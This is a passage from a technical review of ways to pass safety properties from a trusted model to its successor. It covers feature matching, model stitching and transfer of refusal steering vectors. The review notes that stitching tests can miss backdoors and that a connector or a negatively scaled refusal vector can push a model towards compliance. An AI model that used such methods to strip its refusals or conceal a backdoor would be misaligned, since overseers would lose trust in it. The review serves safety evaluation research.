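The guide never changed, and its layers were spread evenly over the student's. When an 18-layer ResNet, a standard image classifier, guided a 50-layer network, its convolutional layers were the targets for every second or third layer of the student.

The students had architectures poorly suited to their tasks. Some were fully connected networks, whose design doesn't account for which pixels are neighbours. One was a ResNet-50 without its skip connections, the shortcuts that carry features past some layers. Others were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last row, which gives perplexity, a measure of text prediction where lower is better. For ImageNet, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's top five guesses.

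| Guide and student | Task | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, deep fully connected network | ImageNet | 1.65 | 7.50 | 13.10 |
| ResNet-18, wide fully connected network | ImageNet | 34.09 | 43.01 | 39.47 |
| ResNet-50, same network without skip connections | ImageNet | 70.02 | 78.91 | 68.17 |
| Transformer, recurrent network | Copying a sequence | 14.35 | 23.27 | 42.56 |
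| Recurrent network, transformer | Odd or even number of ones | 71.98 | 78.49 | 70.38 |
| Transformer, recurrent network | Predicting text | 69.19 | 40.01 | 59.61 |

The untrained ResNet-18 got only 0.24% of ImageNet right, so it had no knowledge to pass on. It still raised the deep fully connected network's accuracy more than the trained ResNet-18 did, though only to 13.10%. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that random features are easier to match, and CKA did usually rise faster with untrained guides. But the ResNet-50 without skip connections and the transformer that counted ones improved only with a trained guide. In text prediction, an untrained guide produced about a third as much improvement as a trained one.

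If a student improves when trained to match a teacher's hidden features, that is weak evidence that the teacher's learning carried over, because part of the gain may come from the teacher's architecture. An easy control is to train another student to match an untrained teacher with the same architecture.

The guides also influenced which mistakes the students made. Subramaniam and colleagues guided one copy of the deep fully connected network with a ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer. They compared networks with

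κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two networks of the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. By this measure, the two students resembled each other about as much as their two guides did.

Matching may not need to last long. In one test, the student was trained to match its guide for only the first 150 steps, and it still avoided the overfitting that had ruined it before. The test tracked only training and validation loss, so we don't know whether the student kept making the same kinds of mistakes as its guide.

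### Inherited weaknesses

Students can also pick up their teacher's particular weaknesses to adversarial images, which are pictures with tiny changes chosen to make a given network misclassify them. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, made adversarial images against a teacher, kept those that fooled it, and showed them to students that had never seen such images. One student trained independently. The others learned from the teacher by imitating its outputs, by matching a middle layer with a hint, or by a contrastive method that pulls the two networks' late features together for the same image and pushes them apart for images of different classes.

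On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 teacher and ResNet-18 students, the images fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the taught students 48% to 52%. The effect was larger on CIFAR-100, as the table of fooling rates (in per cent) shows.

| Teacher and student | Independent | Output imitation | Hint | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, ShuffleNet | 31.23 | 48.62 | 62.63 | 49.41 |
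| VGG-13, VGG-8 | 42.42 | 51.87 | 49.79 | 54.68 |
| ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 36.57 | 43.32 | 43.91 | 46.07 |

Two controls make this finding more convincing. Adversarial images made against an unrelated network fooled independent and taught students about equally often, so distillation had not simply made the taught students easier to fool in general. Ojha and colleagues then picked taught students that were about as accurate as the independent one (69.2% to 70.1%, against 70.0%). The teacher's adversarial images still fooled the taught students more often, so the teacher's weakness had passed on without a gain in accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues report that giving the teacher more weight in a distilled student's loss shifts the transfer further towards the teacher's errors.

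Students also picked up useful properties from their teachers, though hints did not always pass these on. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to ignore changes in colour, then trained students without showing them any such changes. The teacher gave the same answer for an image and its recoloured version 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the independent student, 82.1% for the output-imitating student and 79.5% for the contrastive student. When the teacher lacked this training, the students' scores were considerably lower. The usual hint, which matches a middle layer, had little effect, but matching deeper layers worked better. A student that matches its teacher at a middle layer can still work quite differently in the layers after it.

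Ojha and colleagues offer a simple model of how a student could learn the way its teacher treats images the student never sees. In a linear classifier with m input values, the score for an input x is wᵀx + b. A label shows only which side of the boundary an example falls on, so many choices of w and b fit the labels. The teacher's score gives an exact equation for each example. With m + 1 suitably independent examples, these equations have only one solution, the teacher's own w and b, so the student agrees with the teacher on every input. This does not hold exactly for deep networks, but students that learned from a teacher did have decision boundaries more like the teacher's. On coloured digits that only the teacher had trained on, a score for the overlap between the two networks' decisions was 0.42 for an independent student, 0.67 for one trained to imitate the teacher's outputs and 0.80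 for one trained with hints.

The effect was weaker when the teacher and student had different architectures. When a vision transformer taught a convolutional network, the teacher's adversarial images fooled the student about as often as they fooled an independently trained network. In another such pair, the student's hidden features were no more similar to the teacher's than an independently trained network's were. A developer who changes the architecture between generations should therefore expect fewer of the old model's strengths and weaknesses to carry over.

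### BIRD

Pogoncheff and Beyeler designed BIRD (short for Behavior Induction via Representation-structure Distillation) to pass on wanted behaviour deliberately, including from a small teacher to a larger student with a different task. It has three steps. The developer starts with a teacher that has the wanted property and a student already trained on its own task, then picks one layer in each, and finally fine-tunes the student on its usual data with the loss

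α × task loss + (1 − α) × (1 − CKA).

Both networks process the same batch of the student's images, and only the student changes. The teacher needs no knowledge of the student's classes, since CKA uses only its hidden features. (The formula for CKA printed in the BIRD paper squares both terms in the denominator. This must be a slip, because identical features would then not score 1.)

Most of the tests used the robustness set-up described earlier, with teachers trained on damaged images and students on clean ones. The teachers learned CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the students a harder collection, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. Pogoncheff and Beyeler measured accuracy over clean and damaged test images together, and computed how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

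share of gap recovered = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ceiling − accuracy before).

The ceiling is the accuracy of a student trained directly on damaged images, and the share cannot go below 0 or above 1.

BIRD was compared with five other methods. Three reused the robust network: one trained only a new final layer, one fine-tuned the whole network, and one did both in turn. The fourth, Learning without Forgetting, also fine-tuned the robust network but penalised changes to its features in the next-to-last layer. The fifth used a hint with a linear map, applied to the same layers as BIRD. The table shows accuracy in per cent for transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs.

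| Student | No transfer | Full fine-tuning | Hints | Learning without Forgetting | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 51.31 | 51.12 | 51.53 | 52.21 | 54.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.03 | 51.95 | 52.20 | 55.42 | 57.39 |
| DenseNet-169 | 54.51 | 55.84 | 54.92 | 56.92 | 59.04 |

BIRD gained 4.5 percentage points on average and recovered 32.6% of the gap, against 16.2% for Learning without Forgetting, the next best method. On TinyImageNet it recovered 23.4% with teachers trained on CIFAR-100 (next best 17.8%) and 16.2% with teachers trained on CIFAR-10 (next best 5.8%). It recovered less than half of the gap in every setting. BIRD came first in all nine combinations of student and datasets, but by at most 2.84 points and once by only 0.01.

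Hints raised accuracy by at most about half a point, so the choice of measure mattered a lot. The toy example above suggests why. A student can satisfy a hint and still keep large, noise-sensitive features of its own, because the trained map leaves them out. CKA, by contrast, penalises any large feature that the teacher lacks.

BIRD also worked when the student was much bigger than its teacher. Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested ten student architectures with a small MobileNetV2 as the teacher, and each improved on every pair of datasets. The largest, a ResNet-152 about 25 times the teacher's size, recovered 22.4% of the gap. With a teacher trained only on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 56.55% to 59.75% on CIFAR-100 and from 24.41% to 28.63% on TinyImageNet. This setup resembles a trusted model guiding a more capable successor, although both networks are old and small by current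 standards.

### Which teachers are worth matching?

The main comparison in the BIRD paper lacks an important control, a student matched to an equally accurate teacher that is not robust. A larger experiment partly makes up for this. Pogoncheff and Beyeler trained 144 teachers with four architectures on three datasets, each with randomly selected kinds of damage, so that some became more robust than others. They then used every teacher to guide a ResNet-50 on each dataset, making 432 teacher–student pairs.

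Three measurements of the teacher's features predicted how robust its student would become:

- Probing accuracy is how well a simple linear classifier, trained on the teacher's features, sorts the student's clean images.
- Complementary knowledge is the share of those images that such a classifier gets right when one trained on the student's own features gets them wrong.
- Behavioural relevance is how well individual features still predict the right class when the images are damaged.

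Together they accounted for 73.6% of the variation in results among students trained on CIFAR-10, 85.5% for CIFAR-100 and 81.8% for TinyImageNet. Behavioural relevance alone accounted for more than half of the variation on each dataset. This is good evidence that students became robust because their teachers were, and not just because matching any teacher makes a student more robust. The teacher's competence also mattered, since the weakest teachers, built on the early classifier AlexNet, often failed to help.

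Pogoncheff and Beyeler chose which layers to match by measuring behavioural relevance, which requires damaged images with known labels. To know which layer to copy, a developer who wanted to transfer honesty would need a comparable test for features that support honest answers.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also found that the teacher's own robustness was essential. This work concerns certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to an image within a set size can alter the network's answer. Training for such guarantees usually costs accuracy. De Palma took teachers trained on adversarial images, which resist attacks well but come with no practical guarantee, and pulled the student's features towards theirs. The ideal loss is the worst case over all permitted changes x′ to an image x,

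max ‖h(x′) − h_T(x)‖²,

where h and h_T are the student's and the teacher's features just before the final layer. The student must therefore produce the teacher's clean features even when the image is under attack. Computing this maximum exactly is too hard, so the method mixes a lower estimate from an actual attack with an upper bound. Students reached better combinations of accuracy and guaranteed robustness than the same training without a teacher, and far exceeded their teachers in guarantees. Those guarantees came from the student's own training, with the teacher supplying features that worked well under attack.

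Training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs on clean images can also pass on resistance to attack, but not reliably. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) reports a CIFAR-10 teacher that kept 44.46% accuracy under attack. Its students kept 38% to 40%, while students of an ordinary teacher kept none. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% accuracy under attack produced a student with 1.30%.

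Matching a teacher's features can harm a student when the teacher lacks the property the student needs. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Developers often match these models' features to those of a general image model, hoping to improve their sense of space. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, tested 14 teachers with a student called π0.5 on 16 simulated tasks. Eleven of the teachers were ready-made image or video models. None of these raised the student's success rate by more than one point in the environments it had trained in, and every one lowered it by 10 to 39 points when the lighting, textures and surrounding objects changed.

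Part of this shows up only in longer training runs. After 5,000 training steps, a student matched to one teacher that specialises in 3D geometry was 5.25 points ahead of an unmatched student in familiar environments. That lead was gone by 25,000 steps, and at 50,000 the matched student was 12.88 points behind in changed environments, mostly because it misplaced its gripper.

The only teacher that helped π0.5 was another copy of it that had trained on demonstrations from changed environments, which the student never saw. A related robot model, fine-tuned on the same tasks, did not help. To explain the pattern, Zhang and colleagues scored how well each teacher's features group situations that call for the same action. For every moment in a demonstration, they found the ten most similar moments according to the teacher's features and compared what the human or scripted expert did over the next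 50 steps:

score = 1 − (difference in actions from similar moments / difference in actions from random moments).

A score of 1 means that similar moments always led to identical actions, and 0 means that the features were no better than chance. In changed environments, this score had a correlation of 0.87 with the student's success, compared with 0.17 for the teacher's accuracy at classifying ImageNet, a common way of choosing teachers.

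All eleven ready-made models scored below π0.5, so matching them pulled π0.5 towards features worse than its own. Matching one of them, DINOv2, harmed π0.5 but improved another robot model that scored below DINOv2. Matching a trusted model could likewise harm a successor that already represents some situations better than the trusted model. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a teacher that scores above the student and stopping the matching early. With a smaller robot model, this raised average success by 4.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

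### Is robustness an aligned behaviour?

Pogoncheff and Beyeler present BIRD as a way to transfer aligned behaviour. But if robustness is an ability, BIRD shows only that a small model can teach a large one a skill, which is little evidence that values would transfer too.

Their results answer part of this objection. In the nine main combinations, the students' accuracy rose over all test images but fell by 2.0 to 3.9 points on clean ones, so they did not become better classifiers in general. A teacher that knew ten classes also could not have taught the student to recognise a hundred. The teacher passed on a degree of stability, a tendency to represent a picture in much the same way when it is damaged. This is more specific than skill at the task, and nothing in the student's clean training data required it.

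Refusing a harmful request takes more than stability, however, because the model has to recognise the request and then choose not to do something it could do. Matching geometry might help with recognition, by making the student group harmful requests together as its teacher does, but the choice depends on what later layers do with that group. CKA doesn't measure this. Reversing the sign of every feature keeps CKA at 1, but an unchanged final layer that had refused requests on one side of a boundary would then refuse those on the other. In practice, the student's later layers learn from its own training data. If that data trains it to comply, the student could copy the teacher's grouping of harmful requests perfectly and still help with all of them.

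*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) tested how often models agree with most people about which of three images is the odd one out, which is closer to a tendency than an ability. The researchers first adjusted a teacher's features to fit human judgements, which raised its agreement on broad comparisons from 50.24% to 68.03%. They then trained students to reproduce the similarities between images in the adjusted features. Other students, which learned from the same teacher without the adjustment, gained less agreement with people, and some lost agreement on one type of comparison. The first group had therefore acquired something specific to the adjusted teacher.

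This is the best evidence that feature matching can pass on a tendency and not just a skill. It is also the easiest possible case. The students copied the distances between the teacher's features, and a model's choice of the odd one out follows directly from those distances, while a refusal does not follow so directly from them.

### Language models

Pogoncheff and Beyeler also tried BIRD on language models, with GPT-2 Small as the teacher and two larger versions of GPT-2 as students. The teacher had learned to answer multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The students learned from its answer probabilities, with or without BIRD's penalty on their final-layer features. The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered, with a student trained on the correct answers as the ceiling.

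| Questions | Student | Teacher's outputs only | With BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | GPT-2 Medium | 7.79 | 16.14 |
| SciQ (science) | GPT-2 Large | 17.70 | 24.19 |
| Cosmos QA (common sense) | GPT-2 Medium | 47.00 | 42.76 |
| Cosmos QA (common sense) | GPT-2 Large | 65.51 | 68.02 |

On a third set, BoolQ, neither method lifted the students above their teacher. The gains on the other sets are uncertain because the three runs behind each average differ widely. For GPT-2 Medium on SciQ, BIRD recovered 0%, 27.78% and 26.53%, while training on outputs alone recovered 33.33%, 0% and 12.24%. The averages are 18.1% for BIRD and 15.2% for outputs alone, a much smaller difference than the one in the paper's summary. The task was to answer questions correctly, so even a clear gain would have been a gain in ability rather than honesty, which Pogoncheff and Beyeler list as something still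 to test.

A more selective method matches only the parts of a language model that do a particular job. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains a small student to imitate a circuit, a set of components that researchers have linked to one ability in the teacher. Students trained this way did better than students trained only on the teacher's outputs. The method requires access to the teacher's internals, an identified circuit, and a student that can already do the task weakly. A refusal circuit in a safety-trained model might meet these conditions, but the published tests concern abilities.

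There seem to be no published experiments, in 2026 or earlier, that match hidden features between language models and then test for refusals or honesty against a control teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that benchmark results cannot substitute for such tests. Any kind of distillation loses some of what the teacher had, and a student that keeps the teacher's benchmark score may still have lost its refusal behaviour, fairness or privacy protections.

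The direct evidence on fairness comes from students that imitated a teacher's outputs. Ojha and colleagues trained a face classifier on a balanced set of photographs, and it was about equally accurate for every racial group. They then trained the same network on the same photographs with guidance from a teacher that did worse on one group. Overall accuracy rose, but it rose less for that group, so the student became unfair despite its balanced data. Trying to remove the teacher's bias first may not be enough. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), a teacher whose features kept some bias after such treatment could produce a student more biased than the teacher.

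## Does it mean anything that two models can be stitched together?

After copying structure into a successor, a developer will want to know whether the two models now work alike inside. Model stitching joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other to see whether the hybrid works. If it does, the late layers can use the other model's features for that task. But this is weak evidence that the two models rely on the same cues or would behave alike on other inputs, because researchers have also stitched together models that use entirely different information. Almost all of the stitching experiments use image classifiers.

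### How to stitch two networks

Take two trained networks, A and B. Freeze A's layers up to some point and B's layers after some point, and put a small trainable connector T between them. For an input x, the stitched network computes

S(x) = B_late(T(A_early(x))).

Only T learns. It is usually a linear map plus a constant, applied in the same way at every position of an image or to every token. The tester then compares the stitched network with B alone:

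stitching penalty = loss of S − loss of B.

A penalty near zero means that A's early layers can replace B's without harming performance on the test data.

The connector is necessary because two networks can compute the same features and store them in different orders. It also has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. One control is to stitch in the early layers of an untrained network, in which case the combined model should fail at the task.

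Testers train the connector towards one of three targets:

- With true labels, T minimises the error of S(x) against the correct answer.
- With B's outputs, T minimises the divergence between S(x) and B(x).
- With direct matching, T minimises ‖T(A_early(x)) − B_early(x)‖, the distance between A's translated features and the features B would have computed itself.

### The case for interchangeable features

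Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers and called the resulting hybrids "Franken-CNNs". They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, a classifier with a 43% error rate on ImageNet, with layers from other networks. Without a stitching layer, the hybrids misclassified more than 99% of images. With one, replacing only the first layer left the error at 43%, even when the new layer came from a network trained to recognise places. Replacing all five convolutional layers raised the error to 50% with layers from another ImageNet network and to 65% with layers from the places network. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones are more specific to their task.

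*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) drew a broader conclusion. Its results favoured an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal solution, over a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every network finds its own. Networks that differed only in their random starts could be stitched together at every layer with at most about 3 points of extra error. For networks trained with and without labels, the extra error was at most 5 points. Early layers from an untrained network added a lot of error, especially when they replaced many of B's layers. Better features also improved a weaker network, when early layers trained on 25,000 images were stitched into a network trained on 10,000.

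One of their results, however, suggests that stitching two models together successfully doesn't show that they behave alike. A network trained only to tell animals from objects had learned to give different answers from a ten-class classifier, yet the first half of its layers worked as well in the classifier as the classifier's own.

Bansal and colleagues see it as an advantage that stitching ignores features the task doesn't need. Adding 1,000 random numbers to a network's features lowers its CKA score with other networks, but a connector can drop the extra numbers. However, a safety property may depend on features that the test task doesn't need.

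### A perfect stitch that reveals nothing about texture

Suppose A's early layers describe each picture of an animal with two numbers. The class c is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The texture t is 1 if the animal is striped and 0 if it is plain. B's late layers take a single number and output "cat" if it is positive. The connector T(c, t) = c makes a perfect stitch.

The stitched network leaves out A's late layers and B's early layers, which determine how each whole model reacts to stripes. A's late layers might ignore t, or output "cat" whenever c + 2t is positive, which mislabels every striped dog as a cat, since −1 + 2 = 1. B's early layers might pass on c alone or c + 2t. If all the test pictures show animals without stripes, both models are perfectly accurate and the stitching penalty is zero in all four combinations.

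The test doesn't even show how the stitched network responds to stripes. Because t = 0 in every training picture, the connector T(c, t) = c + wt works equally well for any w. If training ends at w = 2, the stitched network labels striped dogs as cats even when neither A nor B does. The same reasoning applies if t marks a backdoor trigger instead of stripes, so a perfect stitch on clean data is no evidence that either model lacks a backdoor.

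### Models that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, produced such cases in real networks. They trained one network to classify pictures by the shape of a handwritten digit and another to classify them by background colour. They then trained the connector on pictures in which digit and colour always agreed. Whichever layer they stitched at, the colour network's early layers joined to the shape network's late layers were more accurate than the shape network alone.

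The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on plain coloured squares, with no digits in them, into one trained on grey digits. The stitched network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on digits.

They then moved on to larger networks and to "features" that no network had produced, which they made by drawing a random centre for each class and scattering points around it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six places to cut the networks. The last column gives the accuracy that a stitch had to match, which is the accuracy of the unstitched network that supplies the late layers (on ImageNet for the first three rows, on birdsong for the fourth).

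| Early half → late half | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Cut 6 | To match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet network | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network → shape-biased network | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Shape-biased network → ImageNet network | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network → birdsong network | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |

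The second row resembles the toy case, because ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture and the shape-biased network was trained on pictures whose texture was uninformative. The two networks stitched well from the third cut on. Stitching in the reverse direction failed, probably because the shape-biased network was weaker on its own pictures.

Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds when the early half sorts inputs into well-separated clusters, whatever features it uses to sort them. The connector then only has to move each cluster to a place where B's late layers give the required answer. When the researchers scattered the noise more widely, so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. The connector can even move clusters to the wrong places. A digit network stitched to itself learned to call every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2 and so on, especially at later layers. Similarly,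 a connector trained on labels could make a language model's late layers comply with requests they would normally refuse, or refuse requests they would normally answer. The stitched model's refusals would then reflect the labels more than they reflect either original model.

### Distant layers and direct matching

Stitching on true labels also fails to tell layers apart. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image classifiers at every combination of blocks. A layer from A stitched well into almost any earlier point in B, however far apart the two were, although the researchers had expected each layer to match one or two counterparts. Untrained networks mostly failed, as they should. Hernandez and colleagues suspected the connector was "hacking" B by finding unnatural features that happen to produce the right answer. They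 measured how far the connector's output lay from B's usual features, but the distances were too small to confirm this.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) give stronger evidence for hacking in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained detectors to recognise features that a given layer of B would not normally produce. Connectors trained on true labels mostly produced such features, and in many cases the detector could separate them completely from B's own. This happened even in some tests that stitched a layer to itself, where the connector began by copying the features perfectly and training made it worse.

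Balogh and Jelasity also checked how often each method rates the correct layer as the most similar. Within one network, a layer's correct match is itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, it is the layer at the same depth. The table shows the percentage of correct matches for a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer (ViT).

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, ViT |
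|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching on true labels | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Stitching by direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

Direct matching is better because it keeps the connector's output close to features that B can use. But it only requires A's features to predict B's on the test images. If colour and shape always go together in those images, a connector can predict B's shape features from A's colour features.

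Balogh and Jelasity argue that a failed stitch trained on labels can still show that two models are dissimilar, because a connector with so much freedom should succeed if success is possible. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, since training may have failed to find a good connector. A failed stitch is therefore informative only if the same training procedure succeeds on an easy case, such as joining a network to itself.

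### Invariance-aware stitching

A more ambitious repair checks what each network ignores. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, start from random noise and adjust it until A's early layers can barely distinguish it from a real training image x. The synthetic image x′ has to satisfy

‖A_early(x′) − A_early(x)‖ / ‖A_early(x)‖ ≤ ρ

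for a small tolerance ρ. They train the connector on these synthetic images, with B's own response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

The connector receives nearly the same features for x′ as for x. If B also responds similarly to both images, the connector learns the normal translation and works on real images. If B responds to x′ quite differently, the connector learns the wrong translation, and the stitched network disagrees with B on real images. This works only if the target comes from B. When the target is the true label of x, the connector never learns how B responds to x′, and the scores stay as high as in ordinary stitching.

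Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on networks that should differ by increasing amounts from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They stitched four early halves into the classifier: its own, one from another random start, one trained mostly without labels, and one trained on images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The last network relied on the pixel and did little better than chance on normal images, but ordinary stitching gave it a high score in the deep layers with every training target, including direct matching. Under invariance-aware stitching, its score quickly fell to chance, and across the four networks, scores fell more sharply the more a network differed from the classifier.

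In another test, the images contained coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary connectors learned to use the pixels to improve the match, whatever their target. Invariance-aware connectors used them much less, and often hardly at all.

### Robust and non-robust networks again

These tests cast doubt on a surprising result from a 2023 study by Balogh and Jelasity, which trained its connectors on true labels. According to Athanasiadis and colleagues, the study found that networks trained to resist adversarial images were functionally similar to ordinary ones.

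For the re-test, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained two ordinary and two robust networks on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. The robust ones learned from an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. The researchers stitched the networks in every combination of robust and ordinary halves. They trained and tested each connector on either clean or adversarial images only. They scored each stitched network by how closely its class probabilities agreed with B's, not by its accuracy.

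With ordinary stitching on clean images, robust and non-robust networks looked alike. They also looked alike with direct matching on adversarial images, but connectors trained on B's outputs failed on those images when B was not robust. Invariance-aware stitching showed clear differences between the two kinds of network, including on clean images. Pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other pairs, including pairs of ordinary networks. The pattern held for other convolutional networks, for vision transformers, and for larger images.

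A developer who used ordinary stitching to check whether a successor had acquired its teacher's robustness could get a high score even if the successor had acquired none of it.

Invariance-aware scores also have problems. Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so Athanasiadis and colleagues could judge the method only by cases where the answer seemed obvious. The method failed one such case, in which a connector trained on B's outputs could not properly join a large vision transformer to itself. A low score also means only that B can tell apart some synthetic images that A treats as the same, and a deployed model may never receive such images.

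The result also depends on which model supplies the early layers. In the toy case, A's early layers record both class and texture, so they represent two pictures identically only if the pictures share both. B treats such pictures alike, so the stitch from A to B still gets a perfect score. To reveal a difference, the tester has to put B's early layers in front. If those layers record only the class, A's late layers get the same input for striped and plain dogs, which they may normally respond to differently.

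### Usable information about one task

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a mathematical account of what a stitch measures. The usable information that features contain about a task is the amount by which they reduce the prediction error of a restricted set of predictors. Here the predictors are B's late layers, with or without a connector in front. Measuring loss as the negative log-probability of the right answer, Almudévar and Ortega prove that

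usable information in B's features that A's features lack = max(0, lowest loss of S − loss of B).

The right-hand side is the stitching penalty for the best possible connector, with negative values set to zero. A perfect stitch means that A's features provide everything B's late layers need for this task. The reverse may not hold, so a claim of similarity requires a second stitch, from B's features into A's late layers. In tests on 58 image classifiers, the two directions often gave quite different results.

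The choice of task matters just as much. In the toy case, suppose B's features record only the class. If the task is to name the class, A's and B's features are equally useful, and the penalty is zero both ways. Now suppose the task is to say whether the animal is striped, and half of the animals are. Late layers trained to read this from A's features have a loss of 0. With B's features, they can do no better than guess, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

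Almudévar and Ortega also prove that similarity on one task carries over to any coarser version of it. For example, networks whose features are interchangeable for naming 100 kinds of object are also interchangeable for sorting those objects into 20 groups. The result doesn't cover tasks that require different information. Features that are interchangeable for recognizing cats may not be interchangeable for detecting stripes, and the same is true of solving equations and deciding whether to refuse a request. Only features that are interchangeable for reconstructing the whole input are guaranteed to be interchangeable for every task that depends on it.

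Even then, as with feature matching, two language models could both recognise a harmful request and only one of them refuse it.

### What a stitching test of safety would need

Testing refusals would require data that include harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. If the connector's training data contain no harmful requests, nothing determines how it translates the relevant features, as with w in the toy case. But if it trains on labels marking which requests to refuse, it may learn to produce the refusals itself. A reasonable compromise is to include some kinds of harmful request in its training data, use B's own features as the target, and test on other kinds.

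The developer would also need to stitch in both directions and repeat the test with the usual control, a version of A that is equally capable but never learned to refuse. Clustered noise would be another useful control, because the test is too easy if noise can pass it.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) comes closer to such a test. Grant objects that a connector can draw on features that A computes but never uses to produce its own behaviour. The method learns a rotation of each model's features that gathers the behaviourally relevant part into a few coordinates. It then replaces those coordinates in each model with the other's and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Most of the experiments use small networks that count, but Grant also applied the method to versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic, and reports that it could reveal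 the toxicity.

A developer with a good set of harmful requests can also give them to the successor and count the refusals, which tests its behaviour more directly and with less work. Stitching could help show where the refusals come from. If the trusted model's early layers make an otherwise compliant model refuse, and the control version's early layers don't, then the trusted model's early layers carry something that refusal depends on, and a developer would know which part to copy.

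## Can a safety-related direction be moved from one model to another?

A safety-related direction can often be moved from one model to another. A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to a model's hidden features to change its behaviour. Researchers have moved steering vectors for refusal, truthfulness and response language between language models, and many of them still worked. They usually had less effect than the receiving model's own vectors, and transfer worked most clearly when the receiving model could already behave in the desired way. Nearly all of this evidence comes from adjusting finished models, so it doesn't show what a successor would learn in training.

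### Finding and translating a vector

To find a steering vector for refusal, a developer runs a model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, records the hidden features at one layer, and averages each set:

v = mean features on harmful requests − mean features on harmless requests.

While the model runs, the developer adds αv to the features at that layer, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the model away from refusal.

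A second model has different features, often a different number of them, so v means nothing there until someone translates it. The usual method is to run the same ordinary texts through both models and find the matrix W and offset b that best satisfy

features in B ≈ W × (features in A) + b.

Model stitching uses this kind of connector. The offset b cancels when one mapped vector is subtracted from another, since (Wμ₁ + b) − (Wμ₀ + b) = W(μ₁ − μ₀), so the steering vector for model B is Wv.

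Suppose each model has two features, and three ordinary texts give these values:

| Text | Features in A | Features in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (5, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (4, 0) |

When A's first feature rises by 1, B's second rises by 2, and when A's second feature rises by 1, B's first falls by 1. So W turns (x, y) into (−y, 2x), and b is (5, 0). If A's mean features are (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, then v = (2, 0) and Wv = (0, 4). Adding the untranslated v to B would raise B's first feature, which doesn't differ on average between harmful and harmless requests.

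Without text 2, the data would not show what A's first feature corresponds to in B, and Wv would be a guess. Wv would also be a guess if B had no counterpart to that feature. In a real model, Wv would then be small and mostly noise, but several of the methods below rescale the moved vector to a fixed length, so they would push B at full strength in an arbitrary direction. A good experiment therefore compares the effect of the moved vector with that of a random vector of the same length.

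Developers also use directions as probes. A probe p gives the features h a score, p·h, that indicates whether they contain some concept. To use A's probe on B, the developer translates B's features into A's space and scores them there. This requires a map from B to A, whereas moving a steering vector from A to B requires a map from A to B.

### Detecting a concept and changing behaviour

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved both kinds of direction between models of the same family, using maps fitted on general internet text. They trained probes on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, for eight yes-or-no classification tasks. These probes were about as accurate on translated features from the larger Pythia-160M as probes trained directly on that model.

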